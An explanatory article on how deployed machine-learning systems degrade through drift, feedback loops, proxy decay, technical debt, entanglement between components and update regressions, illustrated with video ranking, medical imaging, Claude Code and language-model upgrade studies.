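# Feedback loops and proxy decay in deployed machine-learning systems

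## What a deployed machine-learning system is and how it can get worse

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples to make predictions about new cases. These models rank videos, filter spam, read X-rays and write software. A model that worked well at launch may work badly a year later, even if nobody has changed it. The world may no longer resemble the examples it learned from. Its predictions may have shaped the data that engineers later use to retrain it, which creates a *feedback loop*, a causal path by which a system's outputs affect its own later inputs, training data or measured results. The metrics that engineers watch may also no longer reflect what they are meant to measure, which is called *proxy decay*.

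Most of these troubles start outside the model itself. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, separate the model from the system that makes it useful: the data sources, the code that prepares the data, the servers, the application that consumes the predictions, and the people who run all this and act on the results. *Deployed system* here means that whole arrangement, running on live cases. The learned part can be surprisingly small. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, wrote that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code, the rest being "glue code" that carries data in and out. (Technical debt is the future maintenance cost that a team takes on with a quick choice in design or implementation.)

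### A video ranker from training to retraining

Some short-video apps use a model to rank videos by how long a viewer will probably watch them. In these apps the next video starts without a click, so clicks reveal little about interest and watch time has become the main signal. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training data. Each record covers one showing of one video to one viewer, with the *features* (facts about the user, the video, the context and the session), the length of the video, and the number of seconds watched. Training adjusts the model to bring its predicted watch times as close as possible to the recorded ones.

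The software has to rank videos before anyone knows how long the viewer will stay. It collects candidate videos, computes the features for each, runs the model, and puts the videos with the highest predictions first. *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024) describes such a ranking stage and says that a gain of 0.1% is significant in a stable recommender. A loss of 0.1% would presumably matter as much, and it would be easy to overlook. In *Personalized Tree-Based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short Video Recommendation*, Chen and Lin (2025) report that their model serves more than 400 million users at the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

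The application then logs what it showed and how long each viewer stayed. Features often come from tables that change, such as a running count of comments, so a value that engineers look up a week later for training may differ from the one the model used for its prediction. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to engineering practice at Google, recommends saving the features when the model uses them. YouTube switched its home page to this method and saw significant improvements in quality.

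Finally, engineers retrain the model on the new logs. Big services repeat this cycle quickly. YouTube, for example, says its recommender learns every day from over 80 billion pieces of information. But the logs contain watch times only for videos that the previous model ranked high enough for somebody to see.

### Labels, targets and proxies

In this example, the logged seconds are the *label*, which is the true outcome or correct answer for a case, used to check a prediction. A video's label arrives within minutes and costs almost nothing. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out that a medical diagnosis may come weeks or months after the prediction, and that paying people to label images is often too expensive to do regularly.

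The *target* is what one wants to know or improve, and a label may measure something else. For a video service, the target might be the value that people get from their time there. Logs don't record that value, so engineers use watch time as a *proxy*, a measurement that replaces a target that is late, expensive to measure or unobservable. The two can differ even in a single record. In an example from Liu and colleagues, ten seconds of watch time is nearly all of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. When the logged time exceeds the video's length, their data don't show whether the viewer deliberately replayed the video or it looped automatically. A model could therefore predict every label exactly while the system did little for its viewers.

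YouTube has changed its proxies more than once. It found in 2011 that people who click on a video often do not watch it, and in 2012 it added watch time to the signals behind its recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20%. The change was a failure as measured by views, but YouTube accepted the drop because it believed viewers were getting more of what they valued. It later decided that not all watch time is equal, so it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five. Since most people do not answer surveys, YouTube trained another model to predict the missing answers, and it keeps some real answers out of the training data to check those predictions. This check measures how well the model predicts survey answers, but not whether those answers capture value. YouTube does not rely on any one metric. "No metric on its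 own is a good indicator of value," its director of growth and discovery, Todd Beaupré, said in a September 2026 interview reported by the trade site PPC Land.

### Drift and decay

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives, whether or not it does harm. *Decay* is a decline over time in how well the system serves its purpose. People often confuse the two, partly because drift is easier to measure. In their review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use drift as a stand-in for performance.

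Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is how common each kind of case is, and the second, P(y | x), is how outcomes are distributed among cases of that kind. Either can change. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) defines *covariate shift* as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same, and *concept shift*, or concept drift, as a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. Usage varies a good deal. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(x), whether or not P(y | x) also changes, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) traces complaints about the lack of standard terms back to 2012. It is therefore safer to use plain descriptions, such as a change in the inputs or a change in the relation between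 input and outcome.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the video ranker shows only comedy clips and tutorials, and at launch it correctly predicts an average of 20 seconds for a clip and 40 for a tutorial. The model then stays the same while conditions change.

| Situation | Tutorials, share of showings | Seconds watched per clip | Seconds watched per tutorial | Average watched | Average predicted | Ranks the right kind first? |
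|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 25% | 20 | 40 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| More tutorials | 50% | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Tutorials lose their appeal | 25% | 20 | 16 | 19 | 25 | No |
| The same, while clips gain | 25% | 28 | 16 | 25 | 25 | No |

When there are more tutorials, the inputs drift a long way, but the ranking is as good as before. When tutorials lose their appeal, the inputs and predictions are the same as at launch, but the model now ranks the less watched kind of video first. Comparing the average prediction with the average watch time would show a gap of six seconds. In the last row, the two errors cancel, so these averages match and only a comparison within each kind of video would reveal the problem.

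A change in the inputs alone can still make predictions less accurate. Suppose the model is right on average for both clips and tutorials, but its prediction for a single showing is typically off by 2 seconds for clips and 10 for tutorials. At launch, when tutorials make up a quarter of showings, the average error is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 seconds. Once they make up half, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 seconds. The relation between input and outcome has not changed. The average error rises because more of the showings are tutorials, which the model always predicted less accurately.

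At some hospitals, data have drifted with little sign that the model got worse. Kore and colleagues studied a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 X-rays that a hospital group in Ontario took before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave of the pandemic, after some delay. But the model's AUROC, roughly the chance that it scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, barely changed when averaged over the conditions. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood-culture model from October 2021 to September 2022. That model's AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from the original validations, although the patients that year included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, and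 treatment protocols changed from month to month.

An average score can stay steady even when a model has become worse at recognising one disease. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the patient mix by drawing more patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for single conditions were more sensitive to the change.

Recent work on monitoring distinguishes harmful distribution shifts from benign ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful only if it degrades performance excessively. In *When to Trust a PFN*, a paper on models for tabular data, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) object that tests on the inputs alone also raise alarms over benign shifts.

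### Why such failures are silent

Much ordinary software fails visibly, such as when a page does not load or the error rate climbs, so operators watch response times, availability and error counts. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues explains that a machine-learning system can pass all of these checks while its predictions get worse, because it keeps returning technically valid responses. For example, a predicted watch time of 40 seconds is a valid number even if the viewer stays for only 16, and the feed still fills with videos. Viewers cannot report the loss because they never see the videos that a better ranking would have shown them.

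Retraining can make the damage harder to spot. If a table that supplies one of the features stops updating, retraining shifts weight to other features, and the system keeps working reasonably well while it slowly declines. The Google Play app store once used a table that was six months out of date, and according to Zinkevich, refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

Systems built on language models also fail silently, and agents can do so at more points. An *agent* is a language model that takes several steps toward a goal, using tools such as a file editor or web search and often a stored memory. An early mistake can carry over into later steps, and a correct final answer may hide unsafe or wasteful steps that led to it.

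Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, had such a failure in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of the trouble to a change on March 26 that was meant to save users money and time. The software was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users noticed the decline before the company could reproduce it, and engineers then needed more than a week to confirm the cause. User reports are a weak warning, however, because early complaints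 can be hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic had this difficulty both in this case and in an earlier one, which its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes.

### Four causes of decay

Zinkevich lists three reasons why a model may perform differently in service than in training: the training and serving pipelines handle data differently, the data change in between, or a feedback loop runs through the model. Broadened slightly, these are three causes of decay, and a fourth is a measurement that has lost its meaning. The distinction matters because retraining, the usual remedy, works better against some causes than others.

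The most familiar way a deployed system gets worse is through a change outside it, such as a new disease reaching a hospital or viewers tiring of tutorials. Retraining on recent data generally helps, but how often to retrain depends on the system. According to Zinkevich, most advertising systems need new models daily, while a search model for Google Play can start to do harm in under a month without an update.

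Other decay begins with a change inside the system, as with the stale table and the lost reasoning. The change need not be a bug. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the length of its messages, after weeks of internal testing had found no problems. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Retraining is a poor fix for such faults because it may only teach the model to work around a broken part.

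The system's influence on its own data is harder to see, because nothing has broken and the outside world may not have changed. People click more on whatever is at the top of a page. A model that learns from those clicks will rate the top item as more attractive than it is and keep it there. Zinkevich also imagines a search system that ranks each app by its past clicks for the same query. In tests it matches the system it replaces, so the team launches it, and after that no new app appears, because a new app has no clicks. The system can also affect the outcomes themselves. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that using a predictor in decisions can change the relation between input and outcome even when the inputs stay the same. Retraining on the resulting data may strengthen the loop.

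Finally, the measurement itself can lose its meaning, sometimes overnight, when its definition changes. Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame of a video, and it now calls the old measure, which required a click or a few seconds of watching, an "engaged view" (YouTube, 2026). If 1,000 short videos start to play in a feed and viewers stay past the opening seconds of 600, the view count rises from 600 under the old definition to 1,000 under the new one, even though viewing has not changed. YouTube announced the new definition and left its recommendations as they were, so the ranking did not suffer. A team elsewhere that judged its own work by the raw count would have seen a sudden apparent improvement.

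The slow version is more dangerous because nobody announces it. The definition of a click stays the same, but as titles and thumbnails promise more than the videos deliver, a click gradually becomes weaker evidence that the viewer will like the video. Engineers who retrain on clicks will then get a model that keeps improving at predicting them, even as viewers grow less satisfied with what they find.

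## Technical debt in machine learning

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt. Two decades later, engineers at Google used it to explain why machine-learning systems are quick to launch but expensive to maintain.

### Cunningham's metaphor

*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a program for managing short-term investments. A small team started from a working prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times. Cunningham compared shipping a first version to borrowing money. The principal is the rewrite the code still needs, and the interest is the extra time engineers spend on "not-quite-right code" until they rewrite it.

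Suppose a shortcut saves a team ten days now. Cleaning it up later takes 12 days, and every month until then adds one day of work, the interest on the debt. A team that cleans up after two months spends 14 days in all, so it launches earlier in exchange for four extra days of work. If the product fails after three months and the team scraps it, the shortcut has saved ten days and added three. But a team that waits two years spends 24 days on interest and still has to do the 12-day cleanup.

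Taking on technical debt can be sensible, especially when customers' needs keep changing. The alternative is to work out the whole program in detail before writing any of it, which Cunningham likened to paying in full up front. He warned that unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

### The argument for machine learning

Sculley, Davydov and colleagues applied the metaphor of technical debt to systems that learn from data in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. The longer and better-known version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, followed in 2015. In it, Sculley and colleagues argue that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code as well as some of their own.

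On their account, developers use machine learning when they cannot specify the behaviour they want without data. The data then shape what the system does, across the boundaries that normally separate software components. Repairing the code does not remove this influence, so technical debt builds up in the system as a whole, where engineers who look at one component at a time will miss it.

Machine learning suits a task such as recognising a face, because nobody can write adequate rules for it. But teams also give models jobs that ordinary code could do, and so take on technical debt they could have avoided. In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) describe developers who keep adding instructions such as "respond in JSON" (a standard data format) until the prompt is hard to edit safely. They recommend moving some of these constraints into checks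 in ordinary code.

The claim about boundaries is harder to test. Programmers divide software into modules so that they can change the inside of one without disturbing the others. *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied how well 30 open-source products keep their machine-learning code separate from the rest of the code. It measured how often developers changed both kinds of code together, compared with what random edits would produce. In 12 products this happened frequently. In one of these, a speech-recognition product, the model code directly updated a button on the screen, so changing the button meant changing the model script too. In the other 18, joint changes were rarer than chance would predict, but not as rare as would be expected from fully separate modules.

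That evidence is only indirect. The button is an example of poorly separated code and has little to do with data. A study that counts edits also misses changes in the training data, which can alter a system's behaviour without any edit. The stale table at Google Play was a problem of this kind. The claim is based more on such cases, and on the way models learn, than on any count.

Sculley and colleagues call the usual methods of reducing technical debt insufficient rather than useless, and several of their own remedies are ordinary, such as deleting dead code and reviewing configuration files. Code-level debt is easier to find. *Searching for Build Debt* (Morgenthaler, Gridnev and Bhansali, 2012) describes efforts at Google to measure and reduce debt in the files that control how software is assembled, including targets that no longer build. A program can find such a target by trying to build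 it, but no comparable file lists everything a model has learned from its data.

Ordinary engineering also prevents many failures. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most did not centre on machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that 30% were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems (software that runs across many machines). But these were failures that somebody noticed. A model that slowly gets worse may never cause an outage, so 30% probably understates machine learning's share of the harm.

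The conclusion that hidden costs accumulate has the least direct support. Sculley and colleagues write of "massive ongoing maintenance costs" but give no figures. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports interviews with engineers who run models. The researchers had expected this work to need less human effort than the earlier stages of data science, but found that it also depended on manual work and teams, with on-call rotations and hand-written rules. The interviews show that maintenance is laborious. They do not show that it costs more than maintaining other software, or that the cost grows when a team delays repairs, as the debt metaphor implies.

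### Glue code, jungles and configuration

Sculley and colleagues name several sources of technical debt. One is *glue code*, which connects a system to a general-purpose package and tends to tie the system to that package's peculiarities. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, quote a programmer's comment that begins "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". The programmer had to work around the lack of an official tokenizer, the tool that splits text into the units a language model reads.

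A *pipeline jungle* develops when engineers add data sources one at a time. A video service might collect comment counts with one script, join them to viewing logs with another, and save the result in a file that a third script samples. After a few years, engineers may be afraid to delete the file because they no longer know what depends on it.

Dead experimental code is code that engineers added to a live program to test alternative methods and left there after the tests. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, "apparently" because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

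*Configuration debt* builds up in the settings that choose the data, features and training options. If the software logged a feature incorrectly from September 14 to 17, for instance, engineers have to allow for the error whenever they train on data from those days. A mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and teams may not test the configuration at all.

The estimate that learning code makes up at most 5% of a mature system comes from the paper's discussion of glue code. It is based on experience, not a survey, and the acknowledgments credit "accumulated folk wisdom". Later counts vary widely. The 30 products that Nahar and colleagues studied averaged 23,000 lines of machine-learning code and 971,000 lines of other code, so about 2% was machine learning. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues,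 2024) found a much larger share in 2,928 Python projects, where on average 42% of files and 34% of functions involved machine learning. In projects that applied it to a real-world problem, the figures were 31% and 24%.

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Nahar and colleagues counted lines in finished products for end users. Sens and colleagues counted files and functions, including every function that uses a machine-learning library, and most of the projects they classified by hand were libraries. Neither study supports the other part of the estimate, that the remaining 95% is glue code. One of the 30 products is the video-conferencing app Jitsi Meet, where detecting facial expressions is an add-on. Most of its other code presumably runs video calls and would exist without any model.

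### Can anyone measure the debt?

A bank loan has a balance, and technical debt does not. This is the main objection to the metaphor, and Sculley and colleagues grant it. They add that a team's speed is no evidence of low debt, since moving quickly is often how a team gets into debt. In place of a measure they suggest questions for a team to ask itself:

- How easily can we test an entirely new algorithm at full scale?
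- Which data does the system depend on, counting the sources of its sources?
- How precisely can we measure the effect of a change?
- Does improving one model or signal make others worse?
- How quickly can a new colleague get up to speed?

A team can compare its answers with last year's. But the answers do not measure the total amount of debt, so the team cannot use them to judge whether a month of cleanup is worth more than a month of new features.

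Some researchers have tried to count the technical debts that programmers admit to in comments, such as "TODO: fix this properly". *PromptDebt* (2025) gives an example from language-model software, "TODO Figure out how to create system prompt". Selvanayagam and colleagues used a classifier to find such comments in 477 software projects. It flagged 3.95% of comments in language-model projects, 4.10% in older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in other software. The rate for older machine-learning projects was 1.27 times the rate for other software, while an earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues had found that the machine-learning rate was twice as high.

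Even the smaller gap is uncertain. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects by hand and found that 166 (44%) were false alarms, but they did not report a similar check for the other two groups. If 56% of the flagged comments were genuine in machine-learning projects and 71% in other software, the true rates would both be about 2.3%.

The time before a file's first admitted debt also depends on the age of the project. Bhatia and colleagues had found that this was typically 10 days in machine-learning projects. Selvanayagam and colleagues sampled the same collection of projects several years later and found a figure of 441 days. They think that developers had since deleted or stabilised many of the early experimental files. They also found that programmers had removed only 4.2% of the first debts admitted in each file of the language-model projects,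 compared with about half of admitted debts overall. The figure for ordinary software was also 4.2%, so this persistence is not peculiar to machine learning. Counts of comments also miss the debt that worried Sculley and colleagues most, which programmers have not noticed and so do not mention in comments.

*Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) describes a quarterly survey that asks Google's engineers which kinds of technical debt have slowed them down. Engineers on machine-learning systems report different kinds of debt than engineers who maintain back-end services. But a team of 100 might yield only nine or ten responses, and the survey detects debt only after it has started to cause problems. Jaspan and Green therefore looked for earlier signs of debt in 117 metrics that Google could already extract from its code and records, including the number of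 "TODO" comments. The metrics covered three kinds of debt: degraded code, missing expertise and unfinished migrations to newer technology.

No single metric predicted what engineers reported, and the simple statistical models explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers. A model that combined all the metrics was right more than 80% of the time when it flagged a problem, but it found only 10% to 25% of the problems that engineers reported. Better metrics may exist, since the study used only those already at hand. Jaspan and Green also suggest that debt is hard to measure because it is the gap between the present system and a better one that nobody has built. Code written in Python 2, for example, became a debt when Python 3 became the preferred version of the language, though the code itself had not changed.

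### Debt and "stochastic tax" in agents

In 2026 Hydari and colleagues extended the technical debt metaphor to agents, which can take different steps on different runs of the same request. They define *agentic technical debt* as the liability that builds up when a team patches prompts, memory, tools and controls together faster than it can test them. They distinguish it from *stochastic tax*, the recurring cost of keeping an agent's variable behaviour within acceptable bounds. This cost covers evaluation, monitoring, retries, handing cases to people, retesting after changes, delays, computing and security.

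The difference shows when a team cleans up. Interest stops once a debt is repaid, but even a tidy agent needs checking. In a second paper, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, write each kind of cost as

cost = (F + V · N) · (1 + β · D) · Ψ

Here F is a fixed cost per period, V is the cost per transaction and N is the number of transactions. D is a debt score from 0 to 1, β is how strongly debt raises this kind of cost, and Ψ adjusts for conditions such as the agent's autonomy and the number of tools it uses. With their example values for retries (F = 0, V = $0.04 and β = 2.5), and assuming Ψ = 1, retries for 10,000 transactions a month cost $400 with no debt and $1,000 with a debt score of 0.6. Eliminating the debt would therefore save $600 a month.

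For a complete accounts-payable agent at that volume, the model gives a tax of $0.69 per transaction with no debt and $1.08 at a debt score of 0.6. These figures are illustrative and describe a hypothetical company. The formula assumes that some tax remains at zero debt, so the simulation is not evidence that it does.

The distinction is conceptually useful. It can keep a manager from blaming poor engineering for every rise in cost when the agent may be handling more work. It also clears up a confusion in the older use of the debt metaphor. Sculley and colleagues counted upkeep in a changing world as machine-learning debt, although a model can need retraining even if nobody took a shortcut. Unavoidable running costs therefore predate agents.

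The boundary is less clear in practice because a company's bills show only the total, and splitting it requires a value for β, which Hydari and colleagues acknowledge is usually not observed directly. The name also covers costs that don't come from randomness. In their simulation, the largest cost per transaction is for computing and the text the model processes, which a company would pay for even if every run were identical.

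Researchers also disagree about what the debt is. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) use the same term for debt that arises because agents are autonomous, collaborative and adaptive. Hydari and colleagues would classify some of that debt as part of the tax, since a team cannot remove an agent's autonomy by refactoring.

So far there is little evidence from working systems. Tukur and colleagues reasoned about how 31 known kinds of AI debt would appear in agents but measured none of them. Hydari and colleagues describe one real case, an insurance workflow that one of them observed, in which separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. Each agent added delay, and a change to one could mean retesting the whole chain, but the paper gives no costs. Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code shows that a single added instruction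 can pass weeks of testing and still do harm, but not how much of the cost of running an agent would remain after a thorough clean-up. Hydari and colleagues propose measuring this by comparing costs before and after a team reduces its debt, with usage held roughly constant, but they have not yet reported such a comparison.

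## Entanglement between the parts of a system

The chained agents in the insurance workflow are an example of *entanglement*, in which changing one input, setting or component alters the effect of the others. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. They applied the principle to adding, removing or altering features, and to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. They also made the stronger claim that "No inputs are ever really independent", which the evidence supports only in part.

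### How one feature changes the weight on another

Suppose a simple version of the video ranker predicts *y*, how far a viewer's watch time will be above or below average. It uses two features, one based on the viewer's history with the creator and the other on the viewer's interest in the topic. Each feature equals *y* plus a random error of its own. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

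prediction = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

Let *y* have a variance of 1, and let the two errors have variances s₁ and s₂. If the errors are unrelated to *y* and to each other, training on plenty of data to minimise the squared error gives

w₁ = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₁ · s₂)

w₂ = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₁ · s₂)

When the features are equally noisy (s₁ = s₂ = 1), both weights are 1/3. Suppose engineers improve the first feature and reduce s₁ to 1/4. After retraining, w₁ is 2/3 and w₂ is 1/6. The weight on the second feature has halved, although nobody changed that feature. If the engineers had deleted the first feature instead, w₂ would have risen to 1/2.

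This happens because the features are correlated. Both carry information about *y*, so a more accurate first feature leaves less for the second to add. If the features were uncorrelated, each weight would depend only on that feature's relation to *y*. The entanglement does no harm in this example, since the mean squared error falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

### When a better part makes a worse whole

Other combinations can get worse when one part improves. Suppose three models answer ten yes-or-no questions and the system goes with the majority.

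| Model | Wrong on cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 20% |
| B | 3, 4 | 20% |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 30% |
| Majority of A, B and C | none | 0% |
| New C | 1, 3 | 20% |
| Majority of A, B and new C | 1, 3 | 20% |

No two of the original models make a mistake on the same case, so the majority vote is always correct. The new C makes fewer mistakes, but it shares one with A and one with B, and the majority is now wrong on those two cases. If it had failed on cases 5 and 6 instead, the majority would still be correct on every case. The new model's error rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to install it.

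A *correction cascade* creates a similar problem in a chain of models. Suppose a phone app has a model that predicts 40 seconds of watching for a typical tutorial. Another team needs predictions for televisions, where people watch for 50 seconds, so it trains a small model that adds 10 to the phone prediction. The phone team then finds that its viewers watch for 44 seconds and corrects its model. This removes the phone model's four-second error but raises the television prediction to 54, which is four seconds too high.

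The television team can fix this by retraining its correction. But if a third team has built a correction for children's profiles on top of the television model, that team has to retrain as well, and so on down the chain. Sculley and colleagues warn of an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse, but they give no real example. They suggest either giving the original model features that distinguish the situations, such as the type of device, or building a separate model.

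### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining everything downstream does not always solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a *self-defeating improvement* as one that makes a model better by its own test but makes a model that uses its output worse, even after engineers retrain that second model. They split the second model's error, beyond the lowest achievable, into three parts:

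excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

When one model's output feeds a second model, improving the first can increase any of three errors in the second. The upstream error is the error that even an ideal second model would make because of its inputs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which ruins its output for a model that identifies breeds. The approximation error arises when the second model is too simple to use its inputs well, for example when it can only draw a straight boundary between classes but the improved inputs need a curved one. The estimation error arises when the second model has too few training examples to learn the best rule available to it.

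When two models feed a third, improving one of them may not improve the third. The third model may have depended on the errors of the first two cancelling out, or the improved model may now duplicate what the other already provided.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a system like those in self-driving cars. One model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images. Nearby points shift more, so the system can turn disparities into a three-dimensional map, in which other models detect cars and pedestrians. A new disparity model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector on its output and scored them by average precision, where 100 is perfect.

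| Detector | Score with old disparity model | Score with new disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first type | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second type | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first type | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second type | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new model was more accurate within 20 metres, where error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2, but less accurate beyond that. Most cars were further away, so the car detectors received worse information about them.

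That cannot explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier data on these made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised the scores from 30.53 to 34.20 and from 44.10 to 46.14, so the better inputs had been useful but the original detectors could not take advantage of them.

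The study shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but not that they are common. The losses for cars were only about one point, and perfect disparities would have raised the first car detector's score to 68. Whether the new model was an improvement also depended on the metric. The old model had been trained to minimise depth errors, and a team that measured depth would probably have preferred it.

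Similar effects appear in systems built from language models. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a workflow for designing optical chips. Using the language model with the best score at each step did not improve the overall success rate, and this mixture was worse at choosing components than any workflow that used a single model throughout.

Changes made together can also interact. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that improves itself during use. In one run it adopted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. The balance between its accuracy on real images and on fakes then reversed, and it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of self-improvement did not repair this.

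### Update regressions

A new model can have better average accuracy and still fail on cases that its predecessor got right. Such a failure is a *negative flip*, and engineers call the general problem an *update regression*. Suppose the old model gets 70 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 75. The new model may have gained five cases and lost none, or gained 15 and lost ten. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) divides negative flips by all cases, which gives a rate of 10% in the second situation. Others divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 14%.

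Retraining a model with almost no changes can still cause negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random numbers at the start of training. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If each model was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would break about 5% of cases without improving accuracy. Flips matter most to people and programs that have adapted to the old model, and Yan and colleagues say this is why companies seldom update their classifiers.

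One way to limit flips is to train the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In the *focal distillation* method of Yan and colleagues, the quantity that training minimises is

ordinary loss + Σ (α + β · c) · d

The sum runs over the training examples, d is the distance between the two models' outputs, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, retraining a small image classifier produced negative flips on 2.35% of images instead of 6.44%, while its error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. When the new model was larger, a version of the method reduced flips from 4.89% to 2.90% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%, which cancelled about a tenth of the improvement from the new model. Averaging 16 models in both the old and the new system reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many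 parameters.

Later methods restrict the new model in other ways. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the parameters of the old and new models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects the margins by which old categories outscore the others when a classifier has to learn new categories.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. When a company replaces its base model, the method trains a small add-on to copy the new model where the add-on predicts correctly and the old model where the add-on is wrong. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips on one test by 40% and raised accuracy from 73% to 80%. The method did little when the new model was far better than the old. In one such update, it reduced negative flips in mathematics by only 2% and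 lowered accuracy from 30% to 27%, presumably because the old model, with 3% accuracy, had few correct answers to copy.

### Evidence from language-model upgrades

All these methods need access to the model's parameters or training. A company that rents a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic has no such access and can only measure what an upgrade has changed. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

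| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

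Every upgrade improved the answers to some questions and worsened the answers to others, whether the average rose or fell. The 3.9-point loss in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting errors. A person might not notice such errors, but they could break a program that expects an exact format. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

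A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so it matters to ask each question repeatedly. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked four smaller models 2,000 questions ten times each. Going from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy by 1.6 points but made answers to 10.3% of questions reliably worse. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were noise. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, answers to 12.7% of questions appeared to get worse, but randomly relabelling the two versions could produce a number that high.

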